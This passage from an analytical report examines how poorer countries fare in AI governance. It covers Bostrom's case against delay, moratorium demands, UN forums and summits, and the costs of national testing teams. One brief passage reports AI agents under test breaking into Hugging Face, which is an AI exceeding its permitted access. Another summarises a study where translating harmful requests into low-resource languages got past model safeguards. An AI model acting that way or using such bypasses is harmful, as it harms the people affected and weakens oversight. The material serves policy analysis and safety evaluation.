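In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's argument reckless. He objects that it considers little besides people's own well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He thinks most people would be baffled by the offer of a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. Many also want their children to grow up, humanity to continue, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he expects it to roughly cancel out because the young also want their parents to live.

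Other critics point out that the model compares only a long life, an ordinary life and death. It leaves out the possibility that superintelligence might obey its owners and let them dominate everyone else permanently. A country with no part in building it would have particular reason to fear this, since a successful launch could then be worse for its people than no launch.

Counting only living people makes a large difference. On that basis, a year's delay in Bostrom's simple model is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 2.5 percentage points. If nine more people will be born for each one alive today, which would take less than six centuries at the current rate, and they count equally, a cut of about a quarter of a point would be enough. Bostrom acknowledges that his own earlier work could justify very long delays by counting future people, and leaves that perspective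 for future research.

Roughly nine in ten babies are born outside high-income countries, so an argument that leaves out future people mainly leaves out the descendants of people in poorer countries. But governments spend most of their money on living citizens, and many people think they should. A mother in Lilongwe with a sick child can reasonably care more about that child than about people in the year 2500. She may also want grandchildren, which human extinction would prevent.

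### The call for a moratorium

By September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Häggström had earlier accused Amodei of rushing ahead.

On 29 September a group of civil-society organisations went much further and demanded an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. The title of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the size of the group. Its signatories from the Global South include Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organisation that defends press freedom. The statement, which appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), sets five conditions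 for lifting the moratorium:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, and developers can contain the models and shut them down.
- Companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies have to prevent human rights abuses and environmental damage throughout their supply chains, and their executives can face civil and criminal liability.
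- Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as runaway self-improvement.
- Governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

These conditions would make AI safer for poorer countries, but none of them requires anyone to share the gains from AI. If governments lifted the moratorium once companies had met all five, a country's one-in-ten chance of benefiting might be unchanged.

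The effect of a moratorium on poorer countries depends heavily on whether it stops development or use. If companies stopped training more powerful models, Kenyan clinicians could keep the AI support that already reduces their errors. A ban on deploying and selling frontier models might take that support away, depending on which models governments counted as dangerous. It could also leave a bank in Malawi without the best software for finding its security flaws, while criminals kept the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

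The effect on poorer countries also depends on how a pause comes about. Bostrom prefers the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement body and ends when a rival catches up. This would do poorer countries little harm, but he puts current leads at only a few months. He thinks a government-imposed pause could last much longer, though it might push development into military projects or less cooperative countries, or cause a recession. A recession would hurt poorer countries by reducing their exports and the aid they receive. If military work continued while civilian work stopped, they would face much of the danger and get few of the benefits.

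### What groups from the Global South have asked for

Other groups from the Global South have mostly asked for better terms, not a general halt. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks for finance for AI infrastructure, compulsory sharing of technology and more open-source AI in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026). Meeting these requests would speed up AI's spread in poorer countries, but it wouldn't require anyone to build superintelligence sooner.

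Civil-society groups have put more emphasis on limits. According to Derechos Digitales' *Global South Alliance written submission to the UN Global Dialogue* (2026), the alliance wants red lines for developing and deploying AI. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) calls for AI development that is led by the Global South and respects human rights, the planet's limits and future generations. The two coalitions have 45 and 26 member organisations, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

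In October another 84 signatories, mostly from the Global Majority, asked for oversight centred on human rights. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares their letter with one from July in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help gain time. Pielemeier's organisation helped lead the project behind the October letter. He found that few people had signed more than one of the four letters he compared, so those asking for time and those asking for fairer terms may not be talking to each other much.

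None of these groups can speak for everyone in poorer countries. A Nigerian press-freedom organisation knows a lot about surveillance and censorship, but a patient waiting for a cure might view the moratorium differently. A health minister might, without contradiction, want both faster access to today's models and a much slower approach to superintelligence.

### Choosing for other people

Someone could accept all of Bostrom's calculations and still deny that an AI company may act on them without consent, just as a surgeon who is right about an operation still needs the patient's permission. Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent in the paper, and thinks superintelligence should have the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" (on consent to risk, see "Exposing countries to dangers they did not choose"). Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause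 in superintelligence development* describes an earlier statement calling for a ban on superintelligence research until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public approved.

Neither condition would necessarily protect the poorest people. Low-income countries have less than a tenth of the world's population, so a large global majority could approve a launch that all of those countries opposed, or reject one that most of their people wanted. The next section covers who should count as the public and whether governments can speak for them.

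Delay also affects people who never agreed to it. Someone who dies during a pause, of a disease that superintelligence would have cured, might have chosen to take the risk of a launch. But most people think killing someone is worse than being slow to develop a cure, and extinction, unlike a pause, is irreversible. These are good reasons to ask for stronger consent before a launch than before a pause. Governments that pause AI should still help the people who lose by it, and paying for malaria treatment during the pause would be a cheap way to begin.

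## Who should have a say, and how international forums measure up

People who think superintelligence needs the world's consent still have to decide whose consent counts. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. A group can't solve it by voting, because it would first have to know who may vote. Law and custom have usually settled the question within countries, but nothing comparable settles it for AI. AI affects people everywhere, while a few governments and company boards make most of the decisions about it.

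### Three principles and one training run

Philosophers have given three main answers:

- Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it.
- Under the all-subjected principle, everyone who has to obey a rule should have a say in making it.
- Under the proportionality principle, which Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defended in "Democracy and Proportionality" (2010), people should have influence in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose.

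Suppose a company wants to train a model with ten times the computing power used for any earlier one, and its government must decide whether to allow it. The model might design medicines, but it might also help criminals or escape its developers' control. The table divides the say in this decision among three invented countries that make up the whole world. People in the builder country have the most at stake because their jobs, savings and public finances depend on the company. People in the small poor country come next because an attack would hurt them more.

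| | Builder country | Large outside country | Small poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 million | 600 million | 20 million |
| Stake of each person | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All affected, one vote each | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| All subject to the rule | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion to stakes | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| One vote per country | a third | a third | a third |

The large outside country can decide alone if every affected person has a vote, and the builder can if votes are weighted by stakes. The small country gets at most 3% under any of the principles, and would get only 12% even if each of its people had a stake of 10. It has substantial weight only in the last row, which shows the UN General Assembly's voting rule. None of the principles supports that rule, which gives Barbados about 150 times the weight its population would. Small states defend it as protection against domination by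 large ones, which is a respectable reason but has little to do with how much they have at stake in AI.

The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, best explains why people outside the country building an AI have a complaint. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* points out that misuse, bias and job losses from one country's AI can reach every other country, and concludes that it is ethically important to give those countries a say. But it is hard to decide whom the principle leaves out. A government that refuses permission for a model affects the patient it would have helped to cure, and a government that grants permission affects the depositor whom criminals use the model to rob. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle has to include everyone whom any option might affect,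 which would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

Nozick had already attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, with the example of a woman whom four men want to marry. Her choice matters greatly to all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. The example works because a rejected suitor never had a right to marry her. People do have a right not to be killed, so the example is a good reason to deny people a say over many things that affect them, but not over serious dangers to them. If the principle covers only serious dangers, Malawians get a say over the training run, but not over what the company charges Americans for a subscription.

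The all-subjected principle is easier to apply, because a law usually makes clear whom it binds. Its defenders tend to argue that a government owes a justification to the people it coerces, which is close to Nagel's reason for confining distributive justice to the state. A permit for a training run binds the company, so only the company's own country would decide. Foreigners have a stronger claim to a say when a government makes rules that reach them, as the United States did when it cut off foreign users in June 2026. Okolo and Raji describe a similar effect of European law, which other countries come to follow although it may not suit their economies or their ability to enforce it. The principle fails when a government simply lets something dangerous happen, because foreigners would have no say, however great the danger, if the government had given them no orders.

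Proportionality rightly gives someone who may lose her life more say than someone who may lose an afternoon. But someone has to measure the stakes. Measured in dollars, the stakes of the company and its investors would outweigh those of a whole poor country, and if each government reported its own stakes, all of them would exaggerate. The principle is probably more useful as a rough guide to who should get seats or speaking time than as a formula for counting votes.

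This suggests that the builder's government should make the final decision about the training run, since nobody else can enforce it. It also suggests that people in serious danger elsewhere should be able to influence that decision, although none of the principles gives Malawi or Barbados a veto.

### Who speaks for a country

Governments usually speak for their people abroad, and only they can commit a country to a treaty. But a ruler who wants cheap surveillance may accept a model that his citizens have reason to fear. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, also warns against treating the Global South as if it had one opinion. Poor countries contain rich and powerful groups, and Indigenous peoples may disagree with their own government about who should control their data.

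Civil-society groups can raise issues a government would rather avoid, although nobody elected them and many depend on foreign donors. An assembly of ordinary people chosen by lot is another option. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random worldwide, they would get two or three Malawians, fewer than 100 from all low-income countries, and almost certainly nobody from Barbados. Such an assembly could show what people want once they have heard the evidence, but it couldn't bargain on a country's behalf. A forum probably does best if it hears both governments and independent groups, and doesn't let either claim to speak for the whole country.

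### What a real say requires

Imagine that a minister from a poor country objects to the training run. She can't object if nobody invites her, and an invitation is of little use if the hosts have kept the subject off the programme. She also needs to know roughly what the model could do. Even a well-informed objection achieves nothing if the people in charge can ignore it, or if they answer it badly and she has no further recourse. This gives five questions to ask about any forum:

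- Presence: can every country with a serious stake attend and speak, at a cost it can afford?
- Agenda: can these countries add subjects and change drafts?
- Information: do they get the evidence in time, in a form they can use?
- Reasons: do the decision-makers have to answer objections publicly?
- Objection: can a country delay a decision, refuse to be bound by it, or appeal to someone who can change it?

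Presence is the easiest form of participation for a host to grant. Png draws on earlier research to describe a "paradox of participation", in which organisers invite more people but keep control of the money, the agenda and the decisions. Png also cites a finding that there is little evidence that participation improves the lives of the most vulnerable people in the long run. These are reasons to be cautious about judging a forum by how many countries attend.

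Attending these forums may still be worthwhile. Png also cites research on how developing countries have blocked lopsided proposals and originated international norms that others later took credit for. Png wants these countries to challenge forums that exclude them, contribute their knowledge of local risks, and create their own alternatives, rather than just accept invitations.

### The 118 countries outside in 2024

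In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance, including the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the declaration from the first AI safety summit. Only seven of the UN's 193 members had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026), who was the advisory body's principal researcher, rounds the 118 down to a hundred.

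The seven countries were the members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. No other country could have joined all seven initiatives, because one of them was a statement by G7 ministers. The figure of 118 is therefore much more informative, though it measures only whether countries took part. Indonesia, for example, took part through the G20, a larger group of big economies, but this gave it no power over American laboratories. Only one of the seven initiatives, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, was meant to produce a binding treaty.

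### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Computer Weekly's list of signatories has 28 countries and the European Union. Three of the countries were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and none was in the Caribbean. Rwanda was the only low-income country. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which included neither China nor any African country, met AI companies to discuss testing models before release.

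Ten governments and the European Union, all from this smaller group, issued the leaders' statement at the next summit (Digital Watch, *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, 2024). Later hosts included more countries.

| Summit | Countries behind the main text | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, including the United States and China | Frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, and they would study the risks together |
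| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 at leaders' level, 27 in a ministers' statement | To cooperate on the science of AI safety |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, without the United States and Britain | To make AI inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86, including the United States and China | To promote trustworthy AI through voluntary schemes |

None of these texts was legally binding. Sixteen companies made the most specific promises in the series when they agreed in Seoul to define intolerable risks, but no outside government could enforce those either.

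As the number of countries grew, the content became vaguer. Critics thought the New Delhi declaration was too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). The size of the group may partly explain this, since 86 governments will agree on less than ten would, but the hosts' aims had also changed. Chesterman notes that the organisers of the Paris summit replaced "safety" in its title with "action", and that many attendees thought it was more like a trade show. There was also a new American government, which might not have signed anything stricter in New Delhi.

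Hosting gave India, a large developing country, control of the programme, and the declaration emphasised sharing AI's benefits. India gained from this, but whether Malawi did depends on how far the Indian government's priorities match those of a much poorer country. The Paris summit had a more lasting effect. Its participants reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN scientific panel and a UN global dialogue, both of which every country could take part in (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

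### The UN Scientific Panel

The General Assembly set the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two may come from the same country, so at least 36 come from outside the United States and China. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

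The UN Scientific Panel is most useful as a source of information, since a small finance ministry could never gather the evidence in the July report by itself. The panel has also taken up subjects that matter outside the leading centres. The day before the Bridgetown summit, it published a brief encouraging countries to test AI in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

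But the experts can't make a company hand over its test results. Under their mandate, they also have to inform policy without prescribing it. So if they found strong evidence that our imaginary training run was dangerous, they could publish it but could not tell the American government to stop the run. Members also can't object on behalf of a government.

### Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the rules for AI, first met in Geneva in July. In a speech there, published by the United Nations, Guterres said that the scientists would provide the evidence and that the Dialogue must "give the world direction". IISD, which reports on international negotiations, lists his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

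Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. He can't have meant this literally, because the whole General Assembly adopted resolutions on AI in 2024. He probably meant specialised meetings such as the AI summits. Even so, his figure suggests that attendance has broadened greatly since the advisory body found 118 countries outside the main initiatives.

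The Dialogue gave these countries much less control over what happened afterwards. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* cites the resolution that created the Dialogue, which describes it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit* describes one concrete result, a new coalition of governments and UN agencies on children's rights. The coalition may well help children, but no laboratory had to change or explain its plans.

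Southern civil society got some of what it wanted on the agenda. Before the meeting, the Global South Alliance had asked for red lines, and Guterres made them one of his priorities. Many others had asked for them too, so it is hard to say who persuaded him. The Alliance's joint statement with the Global Digital Justice Forum had also called for AI development led by the Global South, which is much more than a place in the discussion. Guterres's priorities do not require this, since a government could support all of them and still leave all the important decisions to people in California.

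Finlay (2026) argued in September, in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, that people already had a roadmap for dealing with AI's risks. If so, they lack a way to make anyone follow it. The United Nations says the next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Nearly every UN member already has diplomats there, so attending should be cheaper for small states, though a mission with three or four people will struggle to cover AI along with everything else.

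### The Security Council in September

The Security Council took up AI in late September. It is the one UN body that can bind every member state, but it has only 15 members, and five of them, including the United States and China, hold a permanent veto.

The Democratic Republic of Congo holds one of the elected seats until the end of 2027. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the meeting that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", and objected to standards that they had not properly helped to write. The Reuters report, published by Dunya News as *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), describes many appeals for cooperation but no binding decision.

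OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also spoke. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Chesterman points out that a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. That is a reason to hear from the people who make those decisions, even though they are unelected and most governments didn't get a hearing. The meeting would have been more useful if the ministers could have required written answers from the two executives.

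Interest in AI among the UN's members has grown. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the UN debate, counted 128 delegations that raised it in 2026, up from five in 2022. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, later put the total at 135 leaders, up from three in 2017. But ministers can raise a subject in their own speeches without anyone's permission, so these counts are weak evidence that they influence decisions.

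### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November Barbados, a small island state, hosted a special summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown. Two months earlier the Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian had asked for small island states to be included in global AI initiatives "from the outset", as The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports.

More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part in the Bridgetown AI summit, according to 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a report in Chinese by the state news agency Xinhua. The organisers had expected about 150, some of them online, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

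Participants issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua reports that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to build and manage AI. Participants also wanted stronger institutions for responding to AI risks, regional pools of computing power, and support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. The call is not binding, and the organisers had never planned a negotiated outcome.

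Bridgetown had a better agenda than most of the earlier meetings. One round table covered access, inclusion and languages, and Prime Minister Mia Mottley could raise her own demands, including payment for damage that AI agents cause. She said that small states often have no chance to give their view of "the rules that affect them". Northern governments still shaped part of the discussion. Finland's minister said the summit had heeded a call by Finland and Norway to control frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Military uses of AI were not on the programme, but Guterres spoke against autonomous weapons.

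The summit did worst on reasons and objection. A company could hear Mottley's demands, sympathise, and leave without promising anything. Some people in Barbados doubted that companies would restrain themselves. Barbados Underground's *AI Governance* (2026), a blog post published 11 days after the summit, asks how self-policing can be realistic when so much power and money are at stake. It complains that a handful of companies get to identify and manage the risks, and that the American government trusts them to build their own guardrails. The post doesn't mention the summit, perhaps because local people expected little from it.

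Robert Chase, in Barbados Today's *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026), took the developers' warnings seriously but wrote that his own thoughts were "closer to home". This is a fair criticism of safety meetings in general, because a conference about losing control of superintelligence can easily overlook what a Barbadian shopkeeper or teacher would want to ask unless local people help write the programme.

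### Guterres's risk management framework

At the end of the summit, Guterres asked governments to begin negotiating a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework and to finish it within a year. According to allAfrica, it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do these things alone.

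Suppose a hospital in Bridgetown wants to use a new American model to summarise patients' records. At present, its managers might have little more than the developer's safety report. Under the framework, they could compare the model's test results with those of other models, read an independent evaluation, and find out whether the model had caused serious incidents elsewhere. Barbadian officials would get help checking how it handled local speech and medical practice. A hospital in Malawi could use most of the same evidence without paying for it again.

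Gill told reporters before the summit that the proposal is something countries can use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. That should make it much easier to finish in a year. But its "transparency requirements" would bind no one until a government put them into law or a buyer put them into a contract. A developer that refused to publish its incidents would break no international rule. The framework would probably help the hospital choose a model, but it would do little about the training run, which could endanger Barbados even if nobody there bought anything.

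Governments also have to choose how to adopt the framework. If they need consensus, any of them can hold it up, and the result may be as vague as the New Delhi declaration. The Tribune's *Why consensus does not always serve small countries* (2026) asks what small states should do when international cooperation can't deliver the measures they need to survive. A veto is less useful to them than it looks. If Barbados blocked the framework, American laboratories would carry on as before, with no framework in place. The result would be the same if the United States blocked it, but the American government might be quite content with that. A majority vote would let other countries go ahead, but without the American government, which has the most power over the laboratories.

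Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the work. The Dialogue in May 2027 falls about halfway through the year he proposed and would be an obvious place for smaller countries to comment on a draft.

### The American government's position

The US government has consistently resisted giving international bodies authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated this at the New Delhi summit, though the United States signed the summit's declaration. According to Dunya News, Trump called concern about AI's risks a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" during the UN meetings of September 2026.

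Some objections to governing AI through the UN are serious. American voters can remove their own government but not a UN committee. Many UN members censor their citizens, and might use international rules to demand that AI models avoid certain subjects. A slow global process could also delay useful products without making anyone safer.

These are good objections to letting the General Assembly decide whether an American company may train a model, but much weaker ones to hearing other countries first and giving them reasons, which would leave the decision in Washington. The claim that the risks are a hoax is also hard to reconcile with the government's decision in June to cut off every foreign user of two models because of what they might do.

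### Small groups or everyone

Small groups can act much faster than the UN. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December 2026) reported that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten principles for responsible AI. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles invited people to a meeting at a Scottish country house. The UN took 22 months from deciding to hold a Dialogue to holding the first meeting. However, the ten principles are only voluntary promises.

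Secrecy is a better reason for keeping some meetings small. If testers discover how to make a model design a dangerous virus, they should not describe the method to 193 delegations. But this applies only to technical details, and governments can openly discuss how much risk a company may take, or who should pay for an accident, without revealing them.

Adan adds that only a few countries can take the most important steps. If the United States and China agreed to stop a type of training run, nearly all such runs would stop, whatever other countries thought. Rules that start in a small group can also spread. A minimum tax on large companies began in the OECD, and more than 130 countries eventually accepted it. But many poorer countries disliked how the OECD had run the tax talks, and in 2023 African governments led a successful vote to start negotiating a tax convention at the UN instead.

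Adan's main practical argument for inclusion is that AI spreads. A country that can't build a dangerous system today may be able to in a few years. Some tools for designing biological weapons need little computing power, so one country that lets people publish them could undo everyone else's precautions. Governments that helped to write the rules are also more likely to enforce them. As a warning, Adan cites two agreements, on investment and anti-counterfeiting, that rich countries negotiated largely among themselves and that later failed. They are imperfect examples, because opposition inside rich countries was a large part of why they failed. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

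The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a better precedent. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed it at first, and China and India stayed out. In 1990 richer countries agreed to a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Starting with a small group got the agreement going quickly, and fairer terms then brought in the countries that could have wrecked it.

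The ozone agreement needed China and India to join because they could make large quantities of the banned chemicals themselves. Malawi could not have wrecked that agreement, and it cannot wreck one on frontier AI. The practical case for inclusion therefore favours countries that could, such as India and Brazil. Barbados and Malawi have to rely mostly on the moral case that they face serious danger from decisions they did not make.

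Some decisions are far more urgent than others. If a model is breaking into banks, its developer should shut it down at once and explain afterwards. But a company plans its largest training runs many months ahead, while it builds data centres and buys chips. The American government could use that time to publish a summary of the risks that leaves out dangerous details, give other governments 60 days to comment, ask the UN Scientific Panel for its view, and answer the main objections in writing. This might not delay the run at all.

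This would give poorer countries a presence, information and reasons. It would also give them some influence on the agenda if their comments could raise new subjects. Their power to object would be weak, since Washington could answer every comment and still approve the run. They would also need people who could find the weak points in a technical risk summary within 60 days, and many of them have nobody who could.

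## The means to test, govern and respond

Suppose the American government published a risk summary before a large training run and gave other countries 60 days to comment. One government's engineers notice that the developer tested the model only in English, and ask for results in other languages. Another government has the same right to object but no one with the expertise to use it. The summary goes to an official who also handles postal services, and after two months the government replies that it has no comment.

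Guterres slightly overstated the case when he said, at the release of the UN Scientific Panel's July report, that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Most governments license medicines that their own officials could not have assessed alone, because they trust the findings of larger regulators. A minister also doesn't need an engineer to object that her people would bear a danger and get none of the profit.

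Relying on other people's judgement works less well for AI, partly because companies still run many of the safety tests on their own models. Foreign testers also choose what to test for. When the British government renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it dropped bias from the institute's work, so a country relying on Britain to check for bias would have had to look elsewhere. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at a law university in Delhi, compares existing and planned AI safety institutes in 11 jurisdictions. It warns that shifts away from safety could affect the Global South, where bias and low digital literacy are still serious risks.

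### What a small national team would do

A poor country could do the essential work with about a dozen people. The table gives a rough estimate, assuming each person costs $40,000 a year including office space. That is several times what a civil servant in a country like Malawi usually earns, but banks and foreign employers would soon hire away good engineers who earned much less.

| Work | Staff | Other costs | Total per year |
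|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before public bodies use them | 4 | $190,000 for model use, rented computing and native speakers | $350,000 |
| Receiving and passing on incident reports | 2 | $40,000 for secure software | $120,000 |
| Protecting payment and power systems | 5 | $150,000 for monitoring tools | $350,000 |
| Keeping and practising an emergency plan | 1 | $40,000 for exercises | $80,000 |
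| Total | 12 | $420,000 | $900,000 |

Before the health ministry bought a translation tool, the testers would try it on questions that nurses ask in their work. They might approve it, reject it, or allow it for leaflets but not for dosage instructions.

The incident desk would collect reports of failures from hospitals, banks and other countries, and warn everyone who used the same product. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A ministry that had just downloaded an open-weight model from it would have wanted to know at once whether its copy was safe. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that a local failure of this kind could spread across borders. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, notes that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already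 use incident reporting to manage dangerous systems, but she doubts that existing practices will be enough for more capable agents.

The staff protecting payment and power systems would keep a list of which systems depend on which suppliers, store backups where an attacker can't reach them, and practise restoring them. Global Issues reports World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and only six in low-income ones. There are about two dozen low-income countries, so most must have none.

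The emergency plan would name the official who may disconnect a model, the replacement supplier, and the services that must be restored first. The plan would probably fail the first time anyone used it, so the budget includes exercises. For example, switching off the benefit system's AI for a quiet morning would show whether the clerks could still process a claim without it.

AI safety institutes in rich countries cost far more. Britain's has a budget of about £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year, and the American one started in 2024 with $10 million. The 12-person team would cost about an eighth as much as Canada's institute and a hundredth as much as Britain's. The team couldn't tell whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon or might escape its developer's control.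 On those dangers, it would have to read what the large institutes had found and ask about anything they had left out.

### Safety in languages other than English

Some African languages describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with a phrase whose word-for-word translation is that she has "thrown away water", according to Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, cited in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A health chatbot that took this literally could miss an emergency, and a test in English would not reveal the fault.

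Safeguards against misuse can fail in some languages too. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 gave harmful help with less than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. When the researchers tried each request in several languages with little training data, at least one translation got harmful help for 79% of the requests. They didn't need to speak any of the languages, so the weakness endangered people everywhere, including where those languages aren't spoken.

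The problem has not gone away, although OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times and today's models may fail less often. In 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute and partners including Japan, Britain and Kenya tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, about 600 in each of ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Both people and an AI system graded the answers. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the AI grader's reliability. A small country therefore can't save money by leaving all the grading to AI.

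The UN Scientific Panel's November brief on capacity also says that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. According to allAfrica, models perform worse and can be less safe in languages including Caribbean creoles. The problem therefore also affects countries such as Barbados, where the official language is English.

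A national team could test a health chatbot in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, in four steps:

1. Nurses write down 200 questions that patients have asked, in the words the patients used.
2. Native speakers translate them into English, so the team can compare the two languages.
3. The chatbot answers both sets, and two clinicians grade each answer without seeing the other's marks.
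4. The team looks for questions that the chatbot gets right in English and wrong in Chichewa.

Such a test is much better at catching a bad system than at proving a good one safe. If the chatbot fails on 10% of 200 questions, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 14%, which is precise enough to reject it. But if it makes no dangerous mistakes in *n* questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, using the usual 95% standard. For 200 questions that is 1.5%, so a chatbot with a perfect score that handled 10,000 consultations a month could still give dangerous advice in 150 of them. The incident desk has to catch those cases once the chatbot is in use.

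Doing this for every language is a much larger job. Digital Watch reports that Africa has over 2,000 documented languages and that the Masakhane African Language Hub works on 50 of them. The leading developers promised at the New Delhi summit to test their models in more languages and to share data on how people use them. This should help, but the promises are voluntary, and the developers will naturally start with languages that have many paying customers.

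### The UN Scientific Panel's advice on capacity

Countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, according to the brief. They can use existing systems, run or adapt open-weight models, or build their own. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel wants countries to choose based on the problem, their available resources and their national priorities.

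Malawi could follow all three routes at once without owning a large data centre. Officials could use a foreign chatbot to draft letters. A university could use rented chips and local data to adapt an open-weight model to answer nurses' questions in Chichewa. Agricultural researchers could build a small model that recognises cassava diseases in phone photos.

The experts found that data has the highest reuse value of anything countries can invest in, but currently receives the least investment. The nurses' questions show why data keeps its value. If they wrote 2,000 questions, a university could use 1,500 to adapt a model and keep 500 back for testing. The same 500 could test a foreign product next year and its replacement the year after, as long as nobody published them. Otherwise, developers might train on them, and the chatbot would pass because it had seen the answers. A chip bought at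 the same time would soon be far behind the newest ones.

Governments may neglect data because its benefits are widely shared. Once a good collection of Chichewa questions exists, many people can use it, so no company has much reason to pay for it alone. A data centre also gives ministers something more visible to promote.

The experts are less convincing when they suggest that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by building narrow systems or adapting open-weight ones. A country can avoid many risks from its own use of AI this way, but not attacks by criminals abroad, so it has to pay for defence even if it chooses the cheapest route to the benefits.

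McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects that how a state should build its capacity is a political choice, not a purely scientific one. Experts can tell a government what adapting a model would cost, but not how much independence from American and Chinese suppliers is worth. If every poor country adapts existing models because that is cheap, almost all of them will depend on models that a few companies chose to release. Malawi might sensibly accept this dependence for now, but India has more reason to spend extra on its own models.

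### Networks, shared chips and a global fund

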